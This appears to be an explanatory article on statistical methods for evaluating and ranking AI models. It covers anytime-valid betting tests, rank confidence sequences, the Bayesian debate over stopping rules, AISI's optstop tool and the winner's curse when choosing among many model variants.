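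Hsu and Shekhar also tried to narrow the interval faster by choosing which questions to ask. They used the records of earlier models to predict which questions the new model would answer correctly. On some data sets, picking questions at random worked better than their adaptive rules. They attribute the adaptive rules' slow progress partly to wrong predictions and partly to giving some questions a very small chance of selection. Answers to those questions must be weighted heavily, which forces the test to make smaller bets.

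### A betting test for two models

Many anytime-valid tests are framed as bets. ERCIM News traces the approach to work in several fields, including Jean Ville's and Joseph Doob's on random processes, John Kelly's on information theory, and Wald's and Robbins's on sequential testing.

Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of capital. Before each item, the gambler stakes a fraction *λ* of the current capital on model A outscoring model B. If the two scores on the item are *X*ᴬ and *X*ᴮ, both between 0 and 1, the item multiplies the capital by

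1 + *λ*(*X*ᴬ − *X*ᴮ).

With pass-or-fail scores, the capital is multiplied by 1 + *λ* if only A passes, multiplied by 1 − *λ* if only B passes, and unchanged if both pass or both fail. Because both models answer the same item, an unusually hard item favors neither.

The null hypothesis is that A is no better than B. If it is true, the expected score difference on each new item is zero or negative, whatever happened on earlier items. Each item therefore multiplies the gambler's capital by an expected factor of at most 1, and no stopping rule can give the gambler an expected profit. The capital is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when one stops.

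Ville proved in 1939 that such a process has a probability of at most *α* of ever reaching 1/*α*. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches 20, and let *p* be the probability that this happens. The capital never becomes negative, so the gambler's expected final capital is at least 20*p*. It is also at most 1, because the bets are fair or unfavorable. So *p* is at most 1/20, or 5%. An operator who announces that A is better when the capital reaches 20 can therefore check the capital after every item, indefinitely, with an error rate of at most 5%.

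Suppose *λ* is 0.5, so a win multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a loss halves it. Ten wins and one loss give 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5 = 28.8, which is above 20, while nine wins and one loss give only 19.2. A one-sided sign test on a number of differing items fixed in advance requires only seven wins and one loss, which give a p-value of 9/256, or 0.035. Without any losses, the bet requires eight wins and the sign test five. In both cases, being able to look at any time requires three more wins.

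These thresholds apply to the claim that A is better. An operator who might also announce that B is better needs a second gambler who bets on B. If each gambler has to reach 40 instead of 20, the chance of any false announcement stays at or below 5%.

### How much to stake

The guarantee holds for any stake the gambler chooses before seeing the item, but the stake strongly affects how long the test takes. If A wins a share *q* of the differing items, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by *q* ln(1 + *λ*) + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *λ*) per differing item. It grows fastest when *λ* = 2*q* − 1.

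For a model that wins 60% of the differing items, the best stake is 0.2, which again gives Wald's test, multiplying the capital by 1.2 after a win and 0.8 after a loss. The capital then takes about 150 differing items on average to reach 20. A fixed-sample sign test needs about as many to have an 80% chance of detecting the same advantage. With a well-chosen stake, checking the results after every item can therefore add few items on average, although a particular run may take much longer.

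With a stake of 0.5, the same model would probably never reach 20, because the capital shrinks over time unless A wins at least 63% of the differing items. Khosravi and Huo saw this effect in simulations of six models with true gaps of about 2 points between neighbors. With a constant stake of 0.25, the simulations established an average of 6.5 of the 15 pairwise differences after 5,000 items, and only 7.0 after 20,000.

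Their remedy is to average the capital of five gamblers with stakes of 0.03, 0.06, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5. An average of e-processes is still an e-process, and this one is never less than a fifth of the best gambler's capital. In the same simulation, it established 14.0 of the 15 differences. It also has a lower limit on the gaps it can reliably detect, which is about half a percentage point when two models differ on 30% of items, however long the evaluation runs.

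The bet can also use the fact that a benchmark is finite. Suppose A is 20 items ahead after 900 of 1,000 items in random order. If A were no better on the whole benchmark, B would have to win the last 100 items by at least 20. Khosravi and Huo adjust the odds for this, so even a tie on the next item adds to the evidence for A.

### Rank confidence sequences

A leaderboard with 20 models has 380 ordered pairs, and each is a chance to make a false claim. The simplest correction is to raise the capital required for a claim about any pair from 20 to 380 × 20, or 7,600. Because capital compounds, reaching 7,600 takes only about three times as long as reaching 20.

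Khosravi and Huo's rank confidence sequences make use of the logical links between pairs. Their method has four steps.

The first step is to run the betting test for every ordered pair. For three models this means six accounts, one for A over B, one for B over A, and so on.

The second step is to list every ordering of the models, including ties, and eliminate those that the evidence contradicts. Three models have 13 orderings. Under each ordering, some of the claims that the gamblers are betting on are false. If the ordering is "B first, A second, C third", for example, the false claims are that A is better than B, that C is better than A and that C is better than B. The evaluator averages the capital in the accounts for those three claims and permanently eliminates the ordering if the average reaches 20.

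Suppose the accounts for A over B and A over C each hold 85 units and the other four are nearly empty. The ordering "B, A, C" contradicts three claims whose accounts average about 28, so it is ruled out. The hardest orderings to rule out are those in which A ties with one other model for first place. Each contradicts four claims, only one of which has much evidence behind it, but the average of about 21 is still high enough. Only the three orderings with A alone in first place remain. A simple correction for six pairs would have required an account to reach 120 before establishing either claim.

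Only one of the 13 orderings is true. Every claim that contradicts it is false, so the gamblers betting on those claims cannot expect a profit, and their average capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The true ordering therefore has at least a 95% chance of surviving, and the method needs no further correction for the number of models.

The third step is to report what all the surviving orderings agree on. In the example, A has rank 1, while B and C each have rank 2 or 3. The report can also state which models are certainly among the top *k* and sort the models into tiers. A model in tier 3 has at least two models established above it. A model may be in tier 1 only because there is not yet enough evidence about it, so a higher tier does not prove that one model is better than another.

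The optional fourth step is to retire models. Once the operator has determined whether a model belongs in the top three, for instance, they can stop testing it and freeze its accounts at their current values. The guarantee still holds because the decision uses only scores already observed. The operator can bring back a retired model only after running it on all the items it missed.

Listing every ordering is practical only up to about eight models, which have 545,835 possible orderings. For longer leaderboards, Khosravi and Huo provide an exact method based on integer programming and a fast shortcut that may establish slightly less.

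### Results on a real leaderboard

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on item-by-item results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. They shuffled the items of six benchmarks 50 times and checked the ranking after every 1% of the items. The table gives the share of real differences between pairs of models, as measured by their scores on the full benchmark, that the method had established.

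| Benchmark | Items | Top 20 models, halfway | Top 20, at the end | All 395 models, halfway | All 395, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 50% | 99% | 86% | 99.6% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 49% | 96% | 77% | 99.2% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 22% | 96% | 78% | 98.9% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 2% | 85% | 26% | 95.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0% | 82% | 48% | 97.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 17% | 82% | 55% | 97.0% |

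Halfway through ARC-Challenge, after nearly 600 items, the method had established almost nothing about the order of the top 20 models. Halfway through MMLU, which is twelve times as long, it sorted those 20 models into only three tiers on average. The figures for all 395 models are much higher because models further apart are easy to separate. The method made a false claim in one of the 900 runs with selected groups of 8 or 20 models.

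The next experiment measured how much testing the operator can save by retiring models. Deciding which of 20 simulated models belonged in the top three took 22% of a full evaluation when testing stopped for each model as soon as its own status was clear, compared with 84% when all the models had to continue until the last one was settled. On MMLU, the same decision for all 395 real models took 6.2% of a full evaluation, because most of them were far from third place. The saving was smaller on shorter benchmarks such as WinoGrande, which took 47%. A complete ranking saves much less, taking 90% of a full evaluation for the 20 simulated models.

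The last experiment measured how much an operator loses by using an anytime-valid method at a single look, when an ordinary one would do. In a simulation of six models with two tied pairs, the ordinary method found 12.98 of the 13 real differences after 2,000 items, and Khosravi and Huo's found 12.79. With near ties, the ordinary method found 11.97 of 15 and theirs found 11.62. On the real data, the best ordinary method was ahead by up to 8 percentage points a quarter of the way through. Halfway through, Khosravi and Huo's method equaled or beat it on five of the six benchmarks.

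That last comparison understates the loss of statistical power from staying valid at every look. On two of the five benchmarks, neither method had established more than 2% of the differences among the top 20 models. Khosravi and Huo's method also adjusts for the fact that half of the benchmark is already known, which the ordinary methods do not. An ordinary test with this adjustment would have a standard error about 29% smaller at that point. The simulation and the early looks are better guides, and they suggest a modest loss of power that is largest when data are scarce.

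### Stopping at scheduled looks

Group-sequential designs are easier to explain and also reduce the amount of testing. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv et al., 2026) uses Pocock's constant threshold to compare pairs of models, adding items in batches of 100. According to Khosravi and Huo, the paper reports large reductions in testing but leaves open how to correct for comparing many pairs.

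Khosravi and Huo built a ten-look version of Pocock's design and applied it to the top-three question for 20 simulated models. It used about as many resources as their own method but settled every model's status in only 56% of runs, compared with 99% for theirs. It made a false claim in 2.7% of runs, even without a correction for the number of pairs. Adding that correction reduced the share of fully settled runs to 3%. Khosravi and Huo were comparing the design with their own method, on a finite benchmark, which suits their method better. The results don't count against using Pocock's design for its original purpose, a single comparison with a few scheduled looks.

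Other tools stop sampling when an estimate is precise enough, regardless of which model is ahead. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one called optstop, which ends sampling when a Bayesian interval for the model's performance is narrow enough or has stopped changing. *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper on this approach, reports that it removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in an evaluation with 200 items and ten repeats of each. Such rules are less prone to false claims than stopping at a significant gap, because an interval can be narrow around any value. But unlike methods based on Ville's inequality, they don't limit the probability of a false claim over many looks.

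### Testing fewer models on each question

Averaging accounts can waste evidence. With 15 models, an ordering without ties rules out 105 claims. If only one of those claims is true, its account has to reach 2,100 by itself to bring the average up to 20. Kuang and Xia (2026) point out this weakness in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* and propose PACE, a method for operators who only want to know which models belong in the top *k*.

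PACE has one betting account for each possible top group and bets on the comparisons that currently contradict that group. Suppose models A, B and C have averaged 0.80, 0.51 and 0.49 so far, and the proposed top two are A and C. Only the comparison between B and C contradicts this, so the whole next bet goes on B outscoring C. On pools of 15 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, PACE needed 41% to 47% fewer questions than rank confidence sequences to identify the top five.

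A second version also chooses which models answer each question. It can skip a model and bring it back if its position becomes doubtful again, which Khosravi and Huo's retirement rule does not allow. This version used 36% to 38% fewer model answers than rank confidence sequences with retirement, but its result is narrower because it does not give the order within the top five. Like most sequential tests, it may also never finish if the fifth and sixth models are exactly tied.

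### Repeated runs and long conversations

Khosravi and Huo's guarantee for a finite benchmark covers the scores the models would get if the operator completed the current run. But many dashboards rerun the same items every week, and the scores vary from run to run. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers this case. Its target is each model's expected score over repeated runs of a fixed benchmark, and the operator may look after every complete run. The difference between single-run and expected scores matters when models are close. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, nine of 20 single-run rankings of ten models differed from the ranking over 20 runs.

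On a fixed benchmark, a test based on betting can give a false result if the gambler can vary the stakes. Suppose model A beats model B by 40 points on one item and loses by 40 on another, so they are equal on average. A gambler who learned this from earlier runs and staked more on the first item would make a profit, and the test would falsely declare A the better model. Gao and colleagues prove that, to rule this out, their type of test must set stakes in proportion to each part's share of the benchmark.

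In conversations and long tasks, an early mistake can affect all the later scores, so counting ten turns of one conversation as ten independent results exaggerates the evidence. Gao and colleagues therefore group dependent scores into blocks and treat each block as one result. The operator must define the blocks before the evaluation, and the blocks must be independent of one another. Runs with different random seeds may still be dependent if, for example, they share a cache, and the operator cannot detect this from the finished table of scores.

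In simulations, Gao and colleagues' method kept the error rate below 5% with both complications present, but an adapted version of a method that expects a stream of independent items did not. On GSM8K, their method settled 41 of the 45 pairs after two complete runs, while the fastest valid competitor needed six. Their method also lets the operator require a minimum difference. Granite-4.1-8B ranked above Phi-4 when any difference counted, but not when the operator required one percentage point, because the measured difference was 0.7 points.

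### Human votes on pairs of answers

On some leaderboards, which have no answer key, people see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, built the SERPANT method for these votes. It maintains an e-process for each pair of models and uses a tournament to choose which models to compare next, so that most votes go to pairs that are still hard to separate.

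SERPANT uses the simple correction, in which every account must reach 20 times the number of ordered pairs. Khosravi and Huo applied this correction and their own to the same simulated evidence from scored items. Theirs established about 7% more real differences after 500 items, but at most 3% more by 4,000, so the choice of correction matters less than the choice of stake. Gao and colleagues also adapted SERPANT for their simulations. It failed there because they applied it to repeated runs of a fixed benchmark, which Gu and colleagues did not design it for.

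Khosravi and Huo's method cannot handle votes, because people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no ranking of the three is correct.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also choose which prompts to show. They ask a language model to predict which ones will lead people to a clear preference, and show those more often. To avoid favoring either side, they weight each vote by how often the prompt should appear divided by how often they show it. Bad predictions then slow the test down but don't raise its error rate. Their method ranked models with about 7% to 22% of the full number of votes.

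### Combining evidence from several teams

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they pool separate trials in a meta-analysis and update it as new results come in. The meta-analysis has no planned last trial. Researchers are also more likely to start another trial if the earlier ones looked promising, so the amount of data depends on the results even if every trial follows its plan. Judith ter Schure and Peter Grünwald proposed e-values as a solution in *ALL-IN Meta-Analysis* (2022). An e-value is the capital a bettor has when the betting stops.

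If each trial collects new data, the reviewers can multiply the trials' e-values, as if one gambler had carried the winnings from each trial to the next. The product keeps its guarantee however many trials there are and whatever prompted them. The same would work for evaluations. If three teams test A against B on separate sets of new items and finish with e-values of 4, 3 and 2, the product is 24, which passes the threshold of 20 even though no single team reached it.

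The calculation is valid only if it includes every team that took part. A fourth team that finished with 0.5 would reduce the product to 12, and leaving that team out would turn an inconclusive result into a false announcement. If the teams all used the same items, their results would not be independent, and the reviewers would have to average the e-values of 4, 3 and 2 instead of multiplying them, giving a combined value of only 3.

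### Conditions for the guarantee

For a finite benchmark, the operator must put the items in random order before the evaluation starts. Many benchmarks group their items by subject. If the first 300 items are all mathematics, the test may quickly come out in favor of the model that is better at mathematics, and the dashboard will then show that model as better on the whole benchmark. The operator can prevent this by shuffling the items once and publishing the random seed.

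Rank confidence sequences also need a fixed set of models. Each new model adds new orderings, so an operator who adds models as they are released must reserve part of the error budget for them in advance or start again. Tests designed for a stable pair of models must be modified before they can be used to detect when a deployed model has changed.

No anytime-valid method protects against changes in what the operator counts. In the example with a stake of 0.5, nine wins and one loss gave a capital of 19.2. If the operator then finds a reason to exclude the item that A lost, the capital doubles to 38.4 and passes the threshold. Giving partial credit on that item could have the same effect.

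Trying several prompts creates a similar problem. An operator who runs two prompt versions and announces whichever version's capital reaches 20 first can have an error rate of nearly 10%. If the operator decides on both versions in advance, averaging their capital brings the limit on the error rate back to 5%. No such repair exists for a version that the operator adds after seeing the results and then reports alone.

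## Whether the stopping rule changes what the data show

The methods above limit how often an operator makes a false announcement. Many Bayesian statisticians think this is the wrong goal. They start with a prior, a probability distribution for what someone believes about a model's pass rate before the test, and use the data to update it to a posterior. The reason for stopping does not affect this calculation. Two operators with the same data therefore have the same evidence, even if one planned every run and the other stopped at a convenient moment.

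### Nine passes and three failures

Suppose a model passes nine of 12 trials and fails three, including the last, and an evaluator tests whether its true pass rate is above 50%. If the evaluator planned to run 12 trials, the one-sided p-value is the probability that a 50% model passes nine or more of them, which is 299/4,096, or 0.073. If the evaluator planned to stop at the third failure, the p-value is the probability that a 50% model passes nine or more trials before that failure. This happens when the first 11 trials include at most two failures, which has a probability of 67/2,048, or 0.033. The same 12 results are therefore significant at the 5% level only under the second plan.

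*The likelihood principle*, a chapter of an online book on Bayesian econometrics, also gives the likelihoods for this standard textbook example. A likelihood is the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of the unknown *θ*.

| | Twelve trials planned | Stop at the third failure |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 220 × *θ*⁹(1 − *θ*)³ | 55 × *θ*⁹(1 − *θ*)³ |
| One-sided p-value against 50% | 0.073 | 0.033 |
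| Likelihood at 75% divided by likelihood at 50% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Posterior probability that *θ* is above 50%, from a uniform prior | 95.4% | 95.4% |

Three failures can fall among 12 trials in 220 ways, but in only 55 ways if the last trial has to be a failure. These constants don't depend on *θ*, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio between any two values of *θ*.

### The argument that the rule is irrelevant

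According to the likelihood principle, the likelihood function contains all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity, so results with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusion. *The Likelihood Principle* (Berger, Wolpert and colleagues, 1988) treats the idea at book length. One consequence is the Stopping Rule Principle, which Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage stated in 1963. Under this principle, *n* observations provide the same evidence whether the experimenter planned *n* from the start or stopped there because of the results.

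When a stopping rule depends only on the data, the results determine whether to stop. The probability of having stopped at that point is therefore 1 under every hypothesis, so it cancels when the hypotheses are compared. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves this in a general setting and traces the principle to work by George Barnard in the 1940s. The proof doesn't cover an operator who stops because of something outside the recorded data, such as a colleague's unpublished results. In that case the decision to stop may itself be evidence about the model.

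Supporters also object that p-values depend on private intentions. Mayo (2013), in *Who is allowed to cheat?*, retells a joke that makes the point. An analyst calls a researcher to say that a result is significant, then calls back to say it isn't, because the experimenter had meant to continue until it was. In a third call, the analyst says the experimenter had planned 169 observations all along, so the result is significant again. The objection has some force for live dashboards, because if the operator never planned an end, nobody can say which fixed-sample or stopping-rule p-value is right.

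Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, tested the Bayesian position with simulations that used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, with the likelihood averaged over a prior if a hypothesis allows several values. Multiplying the odds on a hypothesis before seeing the data by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

Rouder simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, each with ten observations. If posterior odds are accurate, experiments with odds of about 3.5 to 1 for no effect should come from the no-effect group about 3.5 times as often as from the other group. Of the experiments with those odds, 3,072 came from the no-effect group and 858 from the other, a ratio of 3.6. Rouder then let each experiment continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or it had 25 observations. This changed the distribution of the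 odds a lot, but odds of a given size still matched the ratio of experiments from the two groups about as well as they should.

The odds stayed accurate even when Rouder stopped experiments because a p-value had fallen below 0.05. In the same simulation, the significance test's false positive rate rose from 5% to 11.5%. Both results are correct because the false positive rate is calculated only from experiments with no effect, while Rouder took all the experiments that ended with the same odds and counted how many had no effect.

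### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

Peter Armitage raised the best-known objection in a 1959 discussion, published as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). He accepted that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but saw this as a flaw in them. If someone deliberately stopped when the data had moved far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." He also asked whether an experimenter who kept collecting data could push a true null hypothesis as far into the tail of the posterior as desired.

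Savage replied that this was as impossible as a perpetual-motion machine, and gave an example. An urn contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red, and balls are drawn with replacement. Each red draw multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of "mostly red" by 3, and each black draw divides it by 3. To reach a ratio of at least 10, an experimenter must at some point have drawn three more reds than blacks, which gives a ratio of 27. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever getting one red ahead is 1/3, so the chance of ever getting three ahead is 1/27. Even with no limit on the number of draws, the experimenter fails with probability 26/27.

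The same reasoning covers any null hypothesis that specifies a single value, such as a gap of exactly zero. If that hypothesis is true, the chance that a Bayes factor against it ever reaches *k* is at most 1/*k*, by Ville's inequality. The mixture test described earlier is a Bayes factor with a normal prior on the gap between two models. A Bayesian can read a value of 20 as raising the odds of a real gap twentyfold, while a frequentist who rejects the null at that value has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, however many times the data are checked.

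Armitage's objection succeeds against another Bayesian summary, the 95% credible interval computed from a flat prior. A flat prior treats all gaps as equally plausible, and the interval, which contains the gap with 95% posterior probability, is the same as the ordinary 95% confidence interval. An operator can keep adding items until this interval excludes zero, which will eventually happen even if the models are equal. Berger and colleagues concede, in a passage that Mayo quotes, that such an experimenter has persuaded the Bayesian of a difference "and has done so honestly". They maintain that the Bayesian has been misled only from a frequentist point of view.

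A more realistic prior delays this result but doesn't prevent it. For the two models that each pass half of all items, suppose the operator's prior for the gap is normal, centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95% credible interval then excludes zero if the observed gap is above 24 points after 100 items or 4.8 points after 1,000. With a flat prior, the thresholds are 13.9 and 4.4 points. As the data accumulate, the threshold falls towards 1.96 standard errors, and the law of the iterated logarithm again guarantees that the observed gap will eventually cross it if the operator keeps adding items.

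With a broad prior, the chance of falsely raising someone's odds on a positive effect tenfold is at most 1/10, but this limit is an average over all the negative values the prior allows. If the true value is only slightly negative, a determined experimenter is almost sure to succeed. Savage recognized this but thought it harmless, because a person with this prior had been very sure from the start that the value was not close to zero.

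The normal prior above gives a probability of only 1.6% to gaps smaller than a tenth of a point. That may be reasonable for two models from different companies, but it is too low for a tracker that tests one product every day, because the pass rate probably doesn't change at all on most days. An operator who uses this prior and stops when the interval excludes zero will often report changes that did not happen. Assigning some prior probability to a gap of exactly zero solves the problem, and leads back to the Bayes factor and its limit of 1/*k*.

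In the same discussion, David Cox made the related criticism that a Bayesian who gives little probability to a narrow band around zero has "partly prejudged the issue". Savage agreed that such priors often misrepresent people's opinions, but he did not accept that the remedy was a method no prior could justify.

### Mayo's defense of error probabilities

Mayo rejects the claim that stopping rules matter only as private intentions. An experimenter who tries again after every disappointing result follows a different procedure from one who collects 169 observations and stops. If the stopping rule has no limit, the procedure can end only by rejecting the null hypothesis, so it does not seriously test that hypothesis. Anyone can calculate this effect without knowing what the experimenter was thinking.

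The statistician I. J. Good used to say that a frequentist can cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table when ahead. Mayo answered that frequentists who follow their own rules must report the error rate of the whole procedure, whereas Bayesians are free to ignore the repeated attempts. She concluded that Bayesians are the ones allowed to cheat, and Good replied that he had never thought of it that way.

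Savage had learned the principle from Barnard in 1952, but by 1959 Barnard had limited it. He held that the stopping rule is irrelevant when one compares precisely specified hypotheses, but relevant when one asks whether the data fit a single hypothesis and has no definite alternative in mind. His example was someone who tests for extrasensory perception until the results are significant at the one-in-ten-thousand level. Barnard thought it sensible to look at how long this took, and considered the evidence very weak if it took a long time. Savage objected that the alternative is clear enough in this case, since a person with such powers should score somewhat above chance.

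A dashboard user who asks whether the new model passes 60% or 50% of the differing items is comparing specified hypotheses, but one who asks whether anything is odd about the chart is not. Gelman makes a similar distinction in a comment on Mayo's article. He accepts the likelihood principle for inference within a statistical model but not for checking whether the model fits the data. He adds that using the data to decide when to stop matters even for inference, because it makes the conclusions depend more on the statistical model's assumptions.

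### Priors that nobody believes

Rouder's simulation drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) tested a case where the true effects did not come from that prior. They applied a popular Bayesian version of the t-test, with a default prior on effect size, to a made-up fertilizer trial in which the true effect was always 0.3 standard deviations. With ten observations per experiment, the posterior odds were slightly inaccurate. When each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 or it had 25 observations, the error was much larger, and experiments that stopped early overstated the odds of an effect.

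This matters because few researchers believe their priors literally. De Heide and Grünwald illustrate this with Jeffreys' prior, a common default for pass-or-fail data. It gives about ten times as much probability to pass rates below 1% or above 99% as to rates between 49% and 51%. Someone who took this prior literally would accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the rate is in either extreme range and loses a dollar if it is in the middle range. De Heide and Grünwald offered this bet to several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior for testing, and most refused.

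Jeffreys' prior also depends on the stopping rule, so an analysis that uses it violates the likelihood principle. In the 12-trial example, the prior is proportional to *θ*^(−1/2)(1 − *θ*)^(−1/2) if the evaluator planned 12 trials, and to *θ*^(−1/2)(1 − *θ*)^(−1) if the plan was to stop at the third failure. The posterior means are 73.1% and 76.0%, respectively. If a dashboard has no stated stopping rule, a Bayesian who insists on Jeffreys' prior can't tell which version to use.

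When the null hypothesis allows more than one value, the limit of 1/*k* generally does not hold for all of them. For example, if two models answer separate sets of items, the hypothesis that their pass rates are equal does not specify the shared rate. De Heide and Grünwald identify special cases where the limit does hold, including the Bayesian t-test, but warn against extending good results from that test to comparisons of pass rates. Operators can avoid this problem by counting only the items on which the two models' results differ, as in the example of Wald's test, because the null hypothesis then specifies a single value.

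These criticisms show that optional stopping makes mistakes in the prior more harmful. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that even a Bayesian who sincerely holds a prior should expect results to be more sensitive to it than with a fixed sample. The criticisms do not refute the Stopping Rule Principle, which is a theorem about a fixed prior and a correct likelihood.

Rouder's own example of badly chosen hypotheses supports this. The two hypotheses are that the effect is 0.2 or −0.2 standard deviations, while the true effect is zero. An experimenter who stops only when the odds favor the positive effect by 10 to 1, or after 80 observations, reaches those odds twice as often as the reverse. With unlimited data, the experimenter is certain to reach them. Rouder replies that the odds are uninformative here because both hypotheses are badly wrong. That is true, but someone reading a dashboard may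 have no way to know that the hypotheses are wrong.

An operator who will announce many results to people with different priors has good reason to control how often it makes false announcements. A reader with the complete data and a prior they would bet on can reasonably ignore why data collection stopped. A Bayes factor against an exact null hypothesis suits both the operator and the reader, but it needs more data than a credible interval does to exclude zero.

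### The optstop tool

AISI's optstop, released in August 2026, applies the Bayesian position to AI evaluation. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) cites the Stopping Rule Principle as a key reason for the design. Under this principle, the inference is valid regardless of why data collection ended, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the likelihood.

The tool uses a hierarchical model, which estimates the pass rate of each item and of the whole group. For pass-or-fail scores, the log-odds of passing item *i* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The prior for *μ* is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and the prior for *σ* is exponential with mean 1. The model pulls the estimates for items with few repeats towards the group average. The tool reports the average of the items' estimated pass rates and by default stops when the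 97% credible interval for that average is less than 5 points wide.

Pilditch acknowledges that the principle strictly covers only this group-level calculation. The rule optstop uses to stop repeating a single item relies on a "prior" calculated partly from that item's results. Pilditch argues that this prior matters less as repeats accumulate. The exception probably matters little in an evaluation with ten repeats, because even ten passes out of ten leave an interval more than 20 points wide, so the important stopping decisions depend on the group-level rule.

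To test optstop, Pilditch ran nine evaluations to the end, almost all with 2,000 trials, and recorded where it would have stopped. The pass-or-fail evaluations used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on three question sets. The others used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a writing benchmark, with different limits on answer length.

| Type of score | Trials saved | Average difference from the full run |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 59–84% | 0.6 points |
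| Ratings from 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 0.1 points |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 1.1 points |

The largest difference in any setting was 2.2 points. Some savings came from leaving out most of the items. With continuous scores, optstop would have stopped after 54 to 142 trials, before trying all 200 items even once. AISI notes that shorter evaluations would save less.

These differences measure how much stopping early changes the result compared with finishing the same run, not how far the result is from the true pass rate. Pilditch examined error relative to the true rate in a separate simulation without early stopping, with 20 to 100 items and ten repeats of each. Intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

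The likely reason is that the interval describes the average over the items tested, while the simulation's true rate was averaged over an unlimited supply of similar items. In Pilditch's setup, luck in the repeats and luck in the choice of items contribute equally to the error. An interval that accounts for only one of them is too narrow by a factor of √2 and should contain the true rate about 82% of the time, close to what Pilditch found. The interval can therefore be too narrow for a reader who wants to generalize beyond the tested items, even when the stopping rule does no harm.

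Stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, for example at a hazardous task where one success matters, because a run of failures quickly gives a narrow interval near zero. When the estimated pass rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval must be less than 1 point wide. None of the nine evaluations triggered this safeguard, because the lowest pass rate was about 5%.

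Pilditch tested the safeguard on simulated data with a true rate of 1%, in which 0.65% of the trials happened to be successes. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. With it, the tool continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. For this test, however, Pilditch had set the safeguard to apply to estimates below 10% instead of the default 1%. Because 2.7% is above the default threshold, the tool might well have stopped at 120 trials with standard settings. Evaluators looking for rare successes should raise the threshold or turn off early stopping.

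Like the betting tests on a finite benchmark, optstop needs the items to come in random order, but AISI's evaluation software does not shuffle them by default. The order also affected the savings. When Pilditch replayed the evaluations with ratings from 0 to 10 in 15 random orders, optstop saved 96% to 97% of the trials, compared with 57% to 92% originally. The model must also behave consistently during the run. If a company updates it halfway through, the likelihood is wrong because it assumes one fixed set of pass rates, and the Stopping Rule Principle does not correct that error.

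### Selective reporting

Both camps accept the same mathematics. Repeated looks raise the error rate of an ordinary significance test but don't change the likelihood of a complete set of results. Under the Stopping Rule Principle, an operator can stop at any time as long as they report all the results, so they can't discard a disappointing first batch, start again and report only the second.

Suppose the operator in the 12-trial example tried three prompts, ran 12 trials with each and published only the best result, nine passes. Assume also that the prompt doesn't affect the pass rate. For a frequentist, the chance that a model with a 50% pass rate gives at least one result this good is 20%, compared with 7.3% for a single set of 12 trials. A Bayesian who knows about the other prompts has to use the probability that the best of three results is nine passes. This probability is only 1.25 times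 as high at a pass rate of 75% as at 50%, compared with 4.8 times for a single result. A reader who sees only the published 12 trials would calculate 4.8 and could not detect the mistake from those data.

Disclosure is therefore useful under either view. Rouder, who considers optional stopping harmless for Bayesians, still suggests that researchers state their stopping protocol before collecting data. If an operator publishes every run in order and the stopping rule, frequentists can calculate an error rate and Bayesians can apply their own priors.

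## Selecting the best of many models and variants

A leaderboard that puts the highest score first selects partly on luck, as does an operator who publishes only the best of three prompts. Developers may also select this way privately before they submit a model. The top score among several noisy ones is, on average, higher than the winner's true value, an effect known as the winner's curse.

### How far the best score exceeds the truth

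Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a model, each with a true pass rate of 50%, and runs each on its own random set of 1,000 items. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 points. The highest of 27 independent, normally distributed results is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true value, so the developer should expect the highest score to be about 53.2%, even though all 27 variants are equally good. The highest score has about a 50% chance of being more than 1.96 standard errors above 50%, the usual threshold for significance, compared with 2.5% for the score of one variant chosen in advance.

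| Equal variants | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | On 1,000 items | On 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

The excess for *k* variants is at most √(2 ln *k*) standard errors. This bound grows without limit but slowly, so most of the excess comes from the first few dozen variants.

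Variants of one model usually answer the same items and fail on many of the same ones, which reduces the excess. If the scores of every two variants have correlation *ρ*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). For 27 variants on 1,000 items, the excess is 2.2 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.0 point at 0.9.

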